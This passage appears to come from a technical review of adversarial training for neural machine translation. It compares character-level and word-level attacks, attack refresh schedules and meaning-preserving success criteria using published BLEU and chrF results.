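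The paper's loss has three terms. The first is the ordinary loss on the clean sentence. The second is the loss on an altered sentence, which can be either the negative log-likelihood or the KL term. The third uses a discriminator, a second network trained to detect from the encoder's output whether the source sentence was altered. The encoder learns to make the two cases indistinguishable. The paper calls this "adversarial stability training", but the adversary is the discriminator. The altered sentences are made by randomly replacing words with similar ones or by adding random noise to the embeddings, so the method involves no white-box attack.

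Cheng and colleagues set the weights of the last two terms to 1 each after searching over possible values. Weighting the altered sentence's loss by $\beta$ and the clean one's by 1 balances the two losses as a mixing weight of $\alpha=\beta/(1+\beta)$ does, so their choice corresponds to $\alpha=0.5$.

A consistency term cannot replace the clean loss, because a model that ignored the source sentence would make identical predictions for both versions and have a divergence of zero. The weight $\lambda$ needs tuning, because too low a value does little for robustness and too high a value makes the consistency term outweigh the clean loss. The term also does not address edits that change the meaning, such as "nacht" to "nackt".

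A model can also satisfy the term in a subtler way, by making its clean predictions worse until they match the attacked ones. *Cross-Modal Robustness Transfer (CMRT)* (Issam, Semerci and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for models that translate speech directly into text. Its normal training uses a symmetric term that adds the divergences in both directions, but its adversarial training keeps only the direction in the formula above, so that the attacked predictions move towards the clean ones.

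The order of the two distributions alone does not guarantee this, since changing either one can lower the divergence. The safe option is to treat the clean predictions as constants when computing the gradient. *AdvAug* writes the parameters on the clean side as $\hat{\theta}$, which in this line of work usually means that they are held constant.

### Fine-tuning an already trained model

Another option is to train the model normally and add adversarial examples only in a short final phase. Attacks on an untrained model are mostly wasted because it spreads its probability almost evenly over the vocabulary. With 40,000 words, the loss is about 10.6 per token for any source sentence, and no edit raises it much. Starting from a trained model avoids this problem and takes less computation than running attacks throughout training.

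Issam and colleagues trained their model normally for almost 16 hours, then adversarially for 1 hour 46 minutes on the same type of chip. They prepared 50,000 attacked examples in advance, with an attack that changes word inflections to imitate non-native speakers' errors. They attacked the written transcripts because attacked speech is slow to produce. Normal training had taught the model to represent a spoken word and its written form similarly, so in the adversarial phase they could insert the embeddings of a wrongly inflected written word into the representation of a spoken sentence.

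This works only as long as the two kinds of representation stay aligned. Issam and colleagues therefore froze the speech encoder, the part of the model that processes the audio, and updated the rest. They also kept the ordinary translation losses on clean speech and clean text, and tuned $\lambda$. (Clean quality fell as they raised it.)

*A Reinforced Generation of Adversarial Examples for Neural Machine Translation* (2019) uses a simpler method to fine-tune a text model. It trains an agent to make edits that preserve a sentence's meaning but damage its translation, and uses the agent to attack the source side of all 1.3 million Chinese-English training pairs. The trained translation model then continues training on a mix of the attacked and original pairs. Without the original pairs, the model could lose some of its ability to translate clean text, for the same reason as a model trained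 with $\alpha=1$.

### How often to refresh the attacks

Every update to the model makes existing adversarial examples a little out of date. Suppose that "Hazs" is the most damaging misspelling of "Haus", with a loss of 2.7, and "Haks" is next, with 1.9. After some training on "Hazs", its loss falls to 1.2, so a new attack would choose "Haks" instead. If the examples come from a fixed corpus, the model keeps training on "Hazs" until the end, learning less from it each time, and may never train on "Haks".

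Regenerating the attacks once per epoch (one pass through the training data) limits how outdated they become. With mini-batches of 64 sentences, an epoch on Ebrahimi and colleagues' 235,000 French-English pairs takes about 3,700 updates. If all the attacks are generated at the start of the epoch, the last mini-batch trains on edits chosen for the model as it was about 3,700 updates earlier. Generating the attacks at each step removes this delay. Ebrahimi and colleagues may have used either schedule, since they write that they generate examples for every mini-batch at every epoch, but also that they create the examples at the start of each epoch.

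Refreshing the attacks once per epoch saves no computation compared with refreshing them at every step, because both schedules attack each sentence once per epoch. Only refreshing them less often would save computation. Over 20 epochs, attacking at every step produces 20 attacks per sentence, while a corpus prepared once needs only one. For the same total, that single attack could use 20 times as much computation, for example by using beam search instead of a one-shot attack. *PAEG* lies in between, generating a new set of examples each time the model has converged. In Youbi Idrissi and Clinchant's method, a generator that trains alongside the translation model produces the attacks, so how current they are depends on the generator's training.

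No study appears to have compared these schedules on a translation model. The closest evidence is Ivgi and Berant's comparison on other language tasks, where the attacker replaces up to 10 percent of the words with synonyms. In the prepared-once condition, they trained a model, attacked it once on every training example, and trained a new model on the original and attacked examples together. In the other, they attacked the current model at every training step. Robust accuracy is the percentage of test examples that the model gets right and on which neither of two strong attacks succeeds. The table gives results for IMDB (film reviews) and BoolQ (yes/no questions about Wikipedia paragraphs).

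| Training | Robust accuracy, IMDB | Robust accuracy, BoolQ | Training time, IMDB | Training time, BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 41.2 | 50.0 | 1× | 1× |
| 1 random version per example, prepared once | 50.3 | 52.2 | 1.5× | 2.1× |
| 12 random versions per example, prepared once | 60.1 | 63.0 | 11.5× | 13.2× |
| Attack, prepared once | 54.3 | 62.3 | 60.0× | 63.2× |
| Attack at every step | 78.9 | 68.7 | 270.7× | 215.9× |

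Attacking at every step gave by far the best result on IMDB and a clear improvement on BoolQ. Preparing attacks once gave slightly worse results than using 12 random versions of each example and took about five times as long. Ivgi and Berant conclude that preparing attacks once is a poor use of computation.

The gap between the two attack schedules comes partly from variety, not only from keeping the attacks up to date. A model attacked at every step sees a different version of each example in every epoch, while the prepared corpus contains only one. Variety helps by itself, since using more random versions raised the result on IMDB from 50.3 to 60.1. A cleaner test would use several attacked versions of each example, all prepared in advance.

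The schedule also mattered much less on SST-2, a set of short film-review sentences, where robust accuracy was 84.6 with attacks prepared once and 85.3 with attacks at every step. These sentences have only about 28 allowed versions on average, compared with more than $10^{64}$ for the longer IMDB reviews, so a prepared corpus misses fewer of them. Character edits allow far more than 28 versions of a twenty-word sentence, which is some reason to expect fresh attacks to help in translation too. The training times would be quite different, because Ivgi and Berant's search runs the model up to 1,000 times per example, far more often than a one-shot gradient attack.

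Many attacks generated against a model probably still work on it a few thousand updates later, since attacks can carry over even between different architectures. In *A Reinforced Generation of Adversarial Examples for Neural Machine Translation*, agents trained to attack one type of translation network also damaged the output of another type, and vice versa.

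## Does training on character edits protect a character-level model?

In 2018, Ebrahimi and colleagues trained a character-level translation model in eight ways and tested each version on six kinds of text. One version used the on-the-fly attack that picks the best edit for every word. Others used random typos or real human errors, so comparing the versions gives some idea of how much protection comes from choosing the edits with gradients and how much simply from training on misspelt words.

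### Eight ways of training and six tests

The data were TED talk transcripts from the IWSLT 2016 translation campaign, which Belinkov and Bisk had also used. The model translated into English from French (235,000 training pairs), German (210,000) and Czech (122,000), with about 1,100 test sentences per language. It was a charCNN in which a recurrent network processed the word vectors in order.

| Name in the paper | Noise in the training sentences |
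|---|---|
| Vanilla | None |
| Nat | Human errors |
| Key | Keyboard typos |
| Rand | Words with all their letters shuffled |
| Rand+Key+Nat | A mixture of the three above |
| FIDS-B | Random edits |
| FIDS-W | White-box edits |
| Ensemble | Half white-box edits, half human errors and shuffled words |

FIDS stands for flip (replacing a letter), insert, delete and swap, and B and W stand for black-box and white-box. Ebrahimi and colleagues sampled each type of edit in proportion to how often it occurred in the human errors for each language. Swaps were the rarest in all three languages. FIDS-B and FIDS-W used the same proportions, so they differ mainly in how the attacker chooses the position and the letter.

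The six tests were clean text, human errors, keyboard typos, shuffled words, random FIDS edits, and a white-box attack on the model being tested. This was the same one-shot attack that FIDS-W trained on, with one edit in every word.

### Protection depends on which edits the training attack could make

The table gives the main BLEU scores for French.

| Training | Clean | Human errors | Keyboard typos | Shuffled words | Random edits | White-box attack |
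|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 37.54 | 19.17 | 12.12 | 4.75 | 6.85 | 5.36 |
| Nat | 26.35 | 33.23 | 11.16 | 5.32 | 8.28 | 6.65 |
| FIDS-B | 34.48 | 21.59 | 28.48 | 6.82 | 32.62 | 13.60 |
| FIDS-W | 37.15 | 23.65 | 31.18 | 7.78 | 32.72 | 31.94 |
| Rand+Key+Nat | 34.55 | 30.74 | 32.82 | 34.01 | 12.05 | 7.08 |
| Ensemble | 37.81 | 30.27 | 29.36 | 34.42 | 32.00 | 30.01 |

White-box training raised the model's score under the white-box attack from 5.36 to 31.94. Its score on clean text fell by 0.39 points, which could easily be chance.

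FIDS-W also did well on keyboard typos, although it was not trained on them specifically. A keyboard typo replaces a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard, and the training attack could make the same replacement whenever the result was not a real word. Most keyboard typos therefore lie inside $S(x)$, the set of allowed edits in the min-max formula. Human errors lie partly inside it, since about 70 percent of the French ones are single edits. Shuffled words are mostly outside it, because shuffling a long word takes many edits.

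The scores follow this order. The next table shows the share of lost BLEU that white-box training recovered. On French keyboard typos, for example, the Vanilla model lost 25.42 points and FIDS-W recovered 19.06 of them, or 75 percent.

| Test | French | German | Czech |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box attack | 83% | 80% | 66% |
| Keyboard typos | 75% | 74% | 60% |
| Human errors | 24% | 31% | 16% |
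| Shuffled words | 9% | 13% | 11% |

The order is the same in German and Czech as in French. The Czech model recovered less than the French model on every test except shuffled words, perhaps because it had about half as much training data. Clean scores also changed little after white-box training. The German score stayed at 31.81, and the Czech score fell from 26.44 to 25.53.

On shuffled words, FIDS-W did better than every other model that had not trained on them. Ebrahimi and colleagues say this supports their claim that training on harder examples also makes a model robust to weaker noise. The result may be too weak to rely on, because the translations are still useless at 7.78 BLEU.

 

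Human errors are a more useful test, and on them the gain was only about 4.5 points in French and German and 2 in Czech. This is partly because many human errors take more than one edit, and probably also because the training attack was not allowed to produce real words. According to Belinkov and Bisk, most of the French errors are wrong accents, homophones and verb endings. Writing "a" (has) for "à" (to) gives a real word, so the attack could never produce that error.

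The paper also incorrectly gives the French Vanilla model's average over the six tests as 15.95, when the six scores average 14.30. The printed figure makes training on human errors (15.16) look worse overall than training on clean text, when it was slightly better, as it was in German and Czech.

### What models learn from random noise

Belinkov and Bisk had already trained the same type of model on fixed noisy copies of the training set, without the clean originals. These are their French BLEU scores.

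| Training noise | Clean | Swapped letters | Shuffled words | Keyboard typos | Human errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.54 | 10.52 | 1.71 | 8.26 | 17.42 |
| Swapped letters | 39.01 | 42.56 | 2.72 | 4.85 | 16.43 |
| Shuffled words | 39.53 | 39.46 | 39.73 | 3.11 | 16.63 |
| Keyboard typos | 38.49 | 10.56 | 1.08 | 38.88 | 16.86 |
| Human errors | 28.77 | 12.45 | 1.03 | 6.61 | 36.00 |
| Shuffled words, typos and human errors | 36.97 | 36.92 | 36.64 | 35.25 | 31.77 |

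Training on shuffled words protected the model against swapped letters, but the reverse was not true. This matches the earlier pattern, since swapping two letters is one way of shuffling a word, but most shuffles are not single swaps. Training on any one of shuffling, keyboard typos or human errors gave almost no protection against the other two.

Training on shuffled words even made keyboard typos more damaging, lowering the score from 8.26 to 3.11. The same happened in German and Czech, and Ebrahimi and colleagues found the same effect in all three languages (in French, the score fell from 12.12 to 8.31). Belinkov and Bisk's analysis of the network suggests why. Each of its 1,000 filters covers six letters and has a separate set of weights for each position. After training on shuffled words, the weights hardly differed between positions, so the filters were roughly averaging the letters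 and ignoring their order. Such a model must identify a word mostly by its set of letters, which a keyboard typo changes.

After training on keyboard typos or human errors, the weights varied much more. The model trained on all three kinds of noise fell in between. Belinkov and Bisk speculate that different filters in this model handle different kinds of noise.

Only models trained on human errors translated human errors well, but training only on those errors made translation of clean text much worse. BLEU on clean text fell by 13.77 in Belinkov and Bisk's French experiment and by 11.19 in Ebrahimi and colleagues'. How the noise was made probably explains much of both effects. Belinkov and Bisk collected lists of known misspellings and replaced every word that had an entry. They used the same lists for training and test sentences, with an average of 2.7 misspellings per French word, so many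 of the misspellings in the test had already appeared in training. A model trained on human errors therefore scored well on them partly because it had learned particular misspellings. FIDS-W's score of 23.65 is a better measure of how well a model handles misspellings it hasn't seen.

The same procedure removes correct spellings. It always replaced words that had an entry, which made up about 40 percent of the words in the French training text. A model trained only on that text would have had few examples of the correct forms of some very common words, which is a good reason for it to do badly on clean text.

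### Mixing the attacks

If protection rarely extends beyond the edits used in training, the obvious remedy is to train on more kinds of edit, as Ebrahimi and colleagues did with their Ensemble model. It didn't score very low on any of the tests. In French, it scored 34.42 on shuffled words, compared with 7.78 for FIDS-W, and 30.01 under the white-box attack. On clean text, it scored 37.81 in French, slightly above the Vanilla model, but fell below Vanilla by 0.27 points in German and 0.99 in Czech.

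The Ensemble model trained directly on human errors and shuffled words, so its scores on those tests are not evidence of transfer. Keyboard typos were the only kind of noise not explicitly included in its training, and on them it scored 1.8 to 2.6 points below FIDS-W in all three languages. It also scored 1.5 to 2.4 points lower than FIDS-W under the white-box attack. Half of its adversarial examples came from other sources, so it was trained on fewer single edits. The gain on shuffled words seems to outweigh these losses if shuffled words are a realistic threat, but few people type them by accident.

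### Do the edits have to be chosen with gradients?

The comparison between FIDS-B and FIDS-W is the best argument for computing attacks during training. Both models trained on the same four types of edit, but under the white-box attack FIDS-W scored 31.94 in French, compared with 13.60 for FIDS-B. FIDS-W also scored much higher in German (26.51 to 10.79) and Czech (19.42 to 8.60).

However, Ebrahimi and colleagues did not test the two models in the same way. They computed the white-box attack on FIDS-W from clean sentences. For models trained on black-box noise, they added that noise to the test sentences before attacking. They consider this fair because each model starts from the kind of text it trained on. But it means that FIDS-B's input had words with both a random edit and a white-box edit, while FIDS-W's had only one edit per word. Some of the 18-point gap must come from this difference,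 but we can't tell how much from the published scores.

FIDS-B may also have seen less clean text. Ebrahimi and colleagues state that FIDS-W trained on both clean and attacked sentences, but they describe FIDS-B as similar to Belinkov and Bisk's approach, which replaced all the clean sentences. FIDS-B scored 2.7 to 3.5 points below FIDS-W on clean text, which is consistent with this explanation. Its deficits on human errors (1.4 to 2.1 points) and keyboard typos (1.8 to 2.7 points) exceeded its deficit on clean text by a few hundredths of a point at most.

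On human errors, FIDS-B kept 63 percent of its clean BLEU in French, 72 percent in German and 63 percent in Czech, while FIDS-W kept 64, 68 and 61 percent. These figures show no sign that gradients helped against ordinary misspellings, and FIDS-W may simply have translated better overall.

The case for white-box training is stronger when the attacker uses gradients. In the *HotFlip* experiments on a news classifier, white-box training protected far better than training on random letter replacements. This was a fairer comparison because it used the same beam-search attack on both models.

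### A better test of random edits

Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, tested random edits under more favourable conditions. They left 60 percent of the words in each training sentence unchanged and applied a random deletion, insertion, replacement or swap, in equal shares, to the rest. They also drew new edits in every epoch, so the training data included most words both correctly spelt and misspelt in many ways. They used the same TED talks and a character-based encoder, but with a transformer, the architecture that has since replaced recurrent networks in most translation systems.

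| | French | German | Czech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text, ordinary training | 39.61 | 34.20 | 27.48 |
| Clean text, training on random edits | 39.94 | 33.53 | 27.09 |
| Human errors, ordinary training | 11.48 | 12.49 | 16.64 |
| Human errors, training on random edits | 19.43 | 23.34 | 18.91 |

Random edits recovered 28 percent of the lost BLEU in French, 50 percent in German and 21 percent in Czech, with almost no loss of quality on clean text. All three figures are higher than FIDS-W's, although the comparison is loose because the architectures differ and the French test contained more errors than Belinkov and Bisk's. Still, these results give little reason to think that a developer who only worries about ordinary misspellings needs to choose edits with gradients, which made training about three times slower. Karpukhin and colleagues did not test their models against a white-box attack,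 so their results don't show how well random edits protect against deliberate attackers.

Belinkov and Bisk found that artificial noise did not prepare a model for human errors. In 2024, Peters and Martins still described the question as open, with contradictory results. The choice of edits may explain part of the contradiction. When Karpukhin and colleagues left deletions out of the German training mixture, the score on human errors fell from 23.34 to 14.96. Leaving out insertions lowered it to 18.81, while leaving out swaps made almost no difference (23.07). Training on replacements alone gave 11.99, slightly worse than training without noise.

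Belinkov and Bisk's artificial noise replaced and rearranged letters but never deleted or inserted them. Yet when they examined about 40 German human errors by hand, 32 percent were missing letters and another 34 percent came from spelling a word as it sounds, which often drops or adds a letter too ("Trozdem" for "Trotzdem"). Karpukhin and colleagues guess that a deletion or insertion changes the distances between the remaining letters, so the model learns to recognise letter patterns that have moved. FIDS-B and FIDS-W both trained on deletions and insertions, which may be why both beat the Vanilla model on human errors in all three languages. The Key model did not beat Vanilla in any language, and the Rand model beat it only in German, by 0.66 points.

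These gains are for text with many errors. Training on random edits added 10.85 BLEU when 39 percent of the German words had errors, 3.39 when about 10 percent did, and only 0.22 when 2.4 percent did. It also made no clear difference on Reddit posts, where the score rose from 23.6 to 24.1 from French into English and fell from 21.1 to 20.6 from English into French. Karpukhin and colleagues point out that such posts differ from standard text mostly in slang, new names, emoji and abbreviations such as "catho" for "catholique", and random typos do not prepare a model for those.

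The amount of noise in training also matters. *Neural Machine Translation for Coptic-French* (2025) imitates damaged manuscripts and scanning errors by deleting, swapping and replacing letters in Coptic verses. Models trained with less noise did better on clean verses, but their scores fell more sharply as the test noise increased. The paper chooses a 50 percent noise level in training as a reasonable compromise when the condition of the manuscripts is unknown.

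### A robust model or a weak attack?

FIDS-W's score of 31.94 comes from the same one-shot attack that it trained on, so it could partly reflect uninformative gradients instead of robustness.

With images, adversarial training can have this effect. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) examined an image classifier trained on attacks that take a single gradient step. The classifier misclassified 26.6 percent of pictures when the attacks used its own gradients, and 36.3 percent when they were computed on a different, undefended network. For an ordinary network the order was reversed, with 69.6 percent for its own gradients and 43.8 percent for the other network's. Training had partly weakened the attack itself, because the loss near each picture had become so sharply curved that the straight-line estimate the attack relies on was misleading.

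For FIDS-W, the nearest equivalent is to compare white-box edits with random ones. The white-box attack lowered its French score to 31.94 and random edits lowered it to 32.72, a difference of 0.78. The difference was 0.87 in German and 0.60 in Czech. Choosing edits by gradient therefore gained the attacker almost nothing, which either a robust model or misleading gradients could explain. The same two explanations could account for the steady fall in training loss on attacked sentences, which Ebrahimi and colleagues read as growing resilience.

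At least some of the protection is real, because random edits and keyboard typos do not depend on gradients, and FIDS-W's scores on those rose by 26 and 19 points. A more thorough attacker might still find damaging edits that the one-shot attack misses. One discouraging sign is that beam search still succeeded against the news classifier 69 percent of the time after white-box training. Attacks borrowed from another model, like those Tramèr and colleagues used, might be too weak a test for text. In *Robustness of Neural Networks for Discrete Input* (2018), Ebrahimi's doctoral dissertation, edits computed against one news classifier raised a second classifier's error rate only from 9.07 to 12.20 percent. A search that measures the true loss of each candidate would be slower but more convincing, and none of the six tests used one.

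### Attacks with a particular goal

Every white-box test in the experiment edited every word to damage the translation as a whole. A real attacker might well prefer to change one word and leave the rest readable. Ebrahimi and colleagues cite a 2017 case in which Facebook's system translated an Arabic post saying "good morning" as "attack them" and police wrongly arrested the post's author. The system had confused the word with another that differed by one character. In one of their own attacks, misspelling the German "Psychotherapeut" as "Psy6hothearpeiut" changed the translation from "therapist" to "psychopath".

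They even recommend judging attackers by such goals, arguing that almost anything breaks an undefended translation model. But they ran these attacks only on the undefended model, so we don't know whether FIDS-W or Ensemble would have resisted them. Only one word is misspelt, and the clean sentence around it should help the model. But "Psy6hothearpeiut" contains several edits in a single word, and the white-box attack used in training never made more than one.

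## Does the attack have to preserve the sentence's meaning?

An attack that changes what a sentence means makes the original reference wrong, and attacks that replace whole words often do this.

Michel and colleagues give the example of the French sentence "Si seulement je pouvais me muscler aussi rapidement" (if only I could build my muscle this fast). Their attack replaces "aussi" with "etc", which makes the end of the sentence nonsense, but the reference translation stays the same and is now wrong. A model trained on this pair learns to translate "etc rapidement" as something like "this fast". With enough such pairs, the model would probably rely less on the words in the source, which would hurt it on clean text, where those words are right.

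Wrong labels also make the tests unreliable. In slides for a talk on the paper, Michel and colleagues start from "He's very friendly". If an attack changes this to "He's pretty friendly" or "He's very freindly", the translation should stay much the same. If the attack changes it to "He's very annoying", a good model will translate the new sentence correctly and score lower against the old reference.

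The reference can become wrong even when the attack leaves the relevant word alone. *Rethinking Targeted Adversarial Attacks For Neural Machine Translation* (2024) studies attacks meant to make a model mistranslate one chosen word. In one example, the reference translates "working" as "工作" (work, as in a job). After the attack, the model writes "作用" (function), which is the correct translation of "working" in the altered sentence, so the example is invalid even though the output differs from the reference. The paper therefore counts an error only if none of the word's reference translations appears in the output, and requires the altered sentence to be fluent and meaningful.

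### Measuring damage to both sentences

Michel and colleagues proposed in 2019 that an attack should count as successful only if it damages the translation more than it damages the source. They give the original source $x$ and the altered source $\hat{x}$ a similarity score $s_{\text{src}}(x,\hat{x})$ between 0 and 1. For the translation, they measure the relative fall in its similarity to the reference:

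$$d_{\text{tgt}}=\max\left(0,\ \frac{s_{\text{tgt}}(y,y_M)-s_{\text{tgt}}(y,\hat{y}_M)}{s_{\text{tgt}}(y,y_M)}\right)$$

Here $y$ is the reference, $y_M$ is the model's translation of the original sentence, and $\hat{y}_M$ is its translation of the altered one. The attack succeeds if

$$s_{\text{src}}+d_{\text{tgt}}>1$$

which is the same as $d_{\text{tgt}}>1-s_{\text{src}}$, with the damage to the translation on the left and the damage to the source on the right.

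The relative fall in score makes languages easier to compare, because translations from French usually score higher than translations from Czech and so have more points to lose. A fall from 60 to 45 and a fall from 40 to 30 both give a $d_{\text{tgt}}$ of 0.25.

A threshold of 1 is sensible because even a model that makes no mistakes can produce a sum near 1. Suppose an attack replaces a quarter of a sentence with unrelated words, and the model translates the result perfectly. The source similarity falls to about 0.75. About a quarter of the translation no longer matches the reference, so $d_{\text{tgt}}$ is about 0.25 and the sum is about 1. Only a clearly higher sum is evidence of a fault in the model.

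### chrF

The framework works with any measure of similarity. Michel and colleagues use chrF, which compares two sentences by the character sequences they share. For sequences of one to six characters, ignoring spaces, it computes the average precision $P$ (the share of the new sentence's sequences that also occur in the original) and the average recall $R$ (the share of the original's sequences that also occur in the new sentence). The usual version gives recall more weight:

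$$\text{chrF}=\frac{5PR}{4P+R}$$

The result is often multiplied by 100. RDchrF, the relative decrease in chrF, is $d_{\text{tgt}}$ computed with chrF. A lower RDchrF means a more robust model.

In the French example, misspelling "aussi" as "asusi" keeps the same letters but breaks up some of the longer sequences, so the altered sentence has a chrF of about 90 against the original. Replacing "aussi" with "etc" gives about 83. A harmless typo and a change that ruins the sentence are only about seven points apart because chrF measures spelling, not meaning. Changing "nacht" to "nackt" would also lower chrF only slightly.

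Michel and colleagues chose chrF because it agreed best with human ratings. They had people rate 900 pairs of original and attacked French sentences, and 1,200 pairs of English references and translations. The scale ran from 0 (completely different, or one sentence is meaningless) to 5 (essentially the same meaning, and both sentences are well formed). The table gives the correlation between the ratings and three automatic measures, including METEOR, which also recognises synonyms and different forms of a word.

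| Sentences rated | BLEU | METEOR | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| French source sentences | 0.415 | 0.440 | 0.586 |
| English translations | 0.357 | 0.478 | 0.497 |
| French, misspelt words only | 0.274 | 0.319 | 0.383 |

In French, chrF was significantly better than METEOR, while in English the difference could be due to chance. A correlation of 0.586 is moderate, and it falls to 0.383 for misspelt words, where chrF explains only about 15 percent of the variation in the ratings. This may be partly because misspelt sentences all keep roughly the same meaning, which leaves little variation to explain. The raters also had no instructions on how to treat typos.

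One of Michel and colleagues' examples shows how the measure can go wrong. Their attack changed "C'était en Juillet 1969" to "C'étiat en Jiullet 1969", which a French reader would understand at once. The sentence is so short that two swaps lowered its source chrF to 54.46. The translation changed from "This was in July 1969" to "This is. in 1969", losing the month, but its RDchrF was 0. The reference was "This is from July, 1969", so the new output apparently gained as much from matching "is" as it lost from omitting "July". The framework counts this attack as a failure, although it kept the meaning of the source and damaged the translation. Averages over thousands of sentences should be less erratic.

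### Three attacks

Michel and colleagues compared three versions of their gradient-based attack, each making three substitutions per sentence.

The unconstrained attack can use any word in the vocabulary, so it produces replacements like "etc" for "aussi".

The nearest-neighbour attack can only replace a word with one of the ten words whose embeddings are closest to its own. These are often related to the original word but can differ in meaning. In one model, the neighbours of "grand" (tall) include its feminine and plural forms, but also "gros" (fat). In "Pourquoi faire cela ?", the attack replaced "pourquoi" (why) with "interrogez" (interrogate). *TransFool* (2023), which presents another word-level attack, also notes that nearest-neighbour attacks don't necessarily produce sentences similar to the original.

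The third attack, CharSwap, misspells words. It swaps adjacent letters inside a word, leaving the first and last in place, until the result is not in the model's vocabulary. If this doesn't work or the word has three letters or fewer, it repeats the last letter instead, so "Ils" becomes "Ilss". Michel and colleagues cite psychological research from 1981 which found that such swaps hardly affect human readers.

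These are the scores for the French word-based LSTM (long short-term memory network, a type of recurrent network), multiplied by 100.

| Attack | Source chrF | RDchrF | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 74.29 | 25.59 | 99.88 |
| Nearest neighbour | 77.62 | 15.22 | 92.84 |
| CharSwap | 86.62 | 23.60 | 110.22 |

On the original scale, CharSwap's sum is 0.866 + 0.236 = 1.10, so it is successful. The unconstrained attack's sum is almost exactly 1, about what a model would produce if it translated the altered sentences faithfully. This attack has the highest RDchrF, so it would look strongest if one ignored the source.

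The pattern holds for the other models. Michel and colleagues attacked word-level and subword-level versions of both LSTMs and transformers, in French, German and Czech. CharSwap's sum was above 1 in all twelve cases, from 1.03 to 1.10. The unconstrained attack's sum was above 1 only once, at 1.005, and the nearest-neighbour attack's sum was never above 1.

The ranking of the two constrained attacks, nearest-neighbour and CharSwap, depends on the measure. When Michel and colleagues scored the source sentences with METEOR, the nearest-neighbour attack preserved meaning better than CharSwap in German and Czech. The chrF metric gives an advantage to attacks such as CharSwap that keep most of a word's letters.

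*TransFool* separates the two kinds of change more directly. Its examples mark which changes in a translation are explained by the replaced words and which are not. The second kind is a clear failure of the model, but finding it requires checking the translations one by one.

*Machine Translation Models Stand Strong in the Face of Adversarial Attacks* (2023) also found character swaps to be the most effective attack by this standard. It used chrF to compare several attacks, mostly on pre-trained English-Russian models, and none had a high success rate.

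### Training on the two kinds of attack

Michel and colleagues then tested whether adversarial training works better when the attack preserves meaning. They trained the word-based LSTM on about 220,000 French, 197,000 German and 114,000 Czech sentence pairs from TED talks, using either unconstrained attacks or CharSwap. Both were one-shot attacks generated on the fly, again with three substitutions per sentence, and the mixing weight $\alpha$ was 0.5 or 1.

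The table gives chrF on clean test sentences, where higher is better.

| Training | α | Czech | German | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 44.21 | 49.30 | 55.67 |
| Unconstrained | 1 | 41.38 | 46.15 | 53.39 |
| CharSwap | 1 | 43.74 | 48.85 | 55.60 |
| Unconstrained | 0.5 | 43.68 | 48.60 | 55.55 |
| CharSwap | 0.5 | 44.57 | 49.14 | 55.88 |

At $\alpha=1$, unconstrained training lowered chrF by 2.3 to 3.2 points (and BLEU by 1.3 to 1.6), while CharSwap training lowered chrF by at most 0.5. Michel and colleagues think this is probably because many of the unconstrained examples have references that no longer fit. They also say that the effect disappears at $\alpha=0.5$, because the model then trains on the original sentences too. Unconstrained training still scored 0.1 to 0.7 points below ordinary training in all three languages, so the effect may not disappear entirely, but differences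 that small could be chance.

The next table gives RDchrF under the CharSwap attack, where lower is better.

| Training | α | Czech | German | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 24.11 | 24.94 | 23.60 |
| Unconstrained | 1 | 25.99 | 26.24 | 25.67 |
| CharSwap | 1 | 16.46 | 17.19 | 15.72 |
| Unconstrained | 0.5 | 26.52 | 27.26 | 24.92 |
| CharSwap | 0.5 | 20.41 | 20.24 | 16.08 |

CharSwap training at $\alpha=1$ lowered RDchrF from about 24 to about 16, so it prevented roughly a third of the damage. At $\alpha=0.5$, it was almost as effective in French but only about half as effective in Czech. The difference between languages has no obvious explanation.

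Unconstrained training raised RDchrF to about 26. The increase was small, between 1.3 and 2.4 points, but occurred in all three languages at both values of $\alpha$. The resulting models were slightly more vulnerable to misspellings than a model with no adversarial training, and at $\alpha=1$ they also translated clean text worse.

Michel and colleagues conclude from these results that training on CharSwap improves robustness and harms clean translation less than training on unconstrained attacks does. The results support that conclusion for these models and this attack, but they are much weaker evidence that preserving the meaning caused the difference.

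### Misspelt words or missing words?

CharSwap only accepts misspellings outside the vocabulary, and the word-based model replaces all of those with the same "unknown" token. To the network, "dierctement" (for "directement") and "engagaent" (for "engageant") therefore look identical. (The spelling can still affect the final output, because the system replaces unknown tokens in its translation with words copied from the source. It does this after the network has finished, so it makes no difference to training.)

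This also means that the gradient formula gives every misspelling of a word the same score. The gradients determine which three words to misspell, but the letters are chosen at random and the choice makes no difference to the network. In effect, CharSwap training hides three words in each sentence and trains the model to produce the full translation anyway. Michel and colleagues note that training at $\alpha=1$ resembles word dropout, a form of regularisation that hides random words during training.

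The attack therefore preserves the meaning for a human reader but not for the model. A French speaker can tell that "Jiullet" means July, but the network receives an unknown token, and nothing else in "C'était en Jiullet 1969" indicates the month. The reference is still a correct translation, but the model can only guess the month. Other sentences have enough context to recover the missing word, so the model can learn something useful from them.

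So the experiment compares training on missing words with training on misleading words. It would be unsurprising if misleading words did more harm, since they give the model false information rather than none. But the experiment changes both whether the reference still fits and whether the model receives a real word or an unknown token. Training on synonyms would separate these two factors, because a synonym is a real word that keeps the reference correct. Even training on the nearest-neighbour attack would have helped a little, but Michel and colleagues report no such model.

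They also report no model trained on random edits. The natural control would be to apply CharSwap to three randomly chosen words in each sentence. If that gave the same protection, the gradients would be unnecessary. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing in the Face of Distributional Shift*, Michel's 2021 doctoral thesis, presents the same experiments without adding either control.

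On clean text, hiding random words (word dropout) can work as well as a gradient-based method. Takase and Kiyono (2021), in *Rethinking Perturbations in Encoder-Decoders for Fast Training*, trained large English-German transformers and averaged their BLEU scores over seven test sets. Ordinary training gave 26.88, word dropout gave 27.52, and shifting the embeddings along the gradient gave 27.34 but trained at a third of the speed of word dropout. The small gains in clean BLEU from CharSwap training at $\alpha=0.5$, between 0.05 and 0.77 points, could well have the same cause. Takase and Kiyono's scores don't show whether word dropout would also protect against misspellings.

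The robustness test is also limited by its use of a single attack, CharSwap, which favored the model that had trained on it over the one that had not. Michel and colleagues had a good reason not to test with the unconstrained attack, since a lower score under it might not reflect a weakness in the model. But they could have used real human errors, for example. They also measured robustness on validation sentences, which researchers normally use for choosing settings, rather than on the test set. This is a smaller concern because it applies to every model in the comparison.

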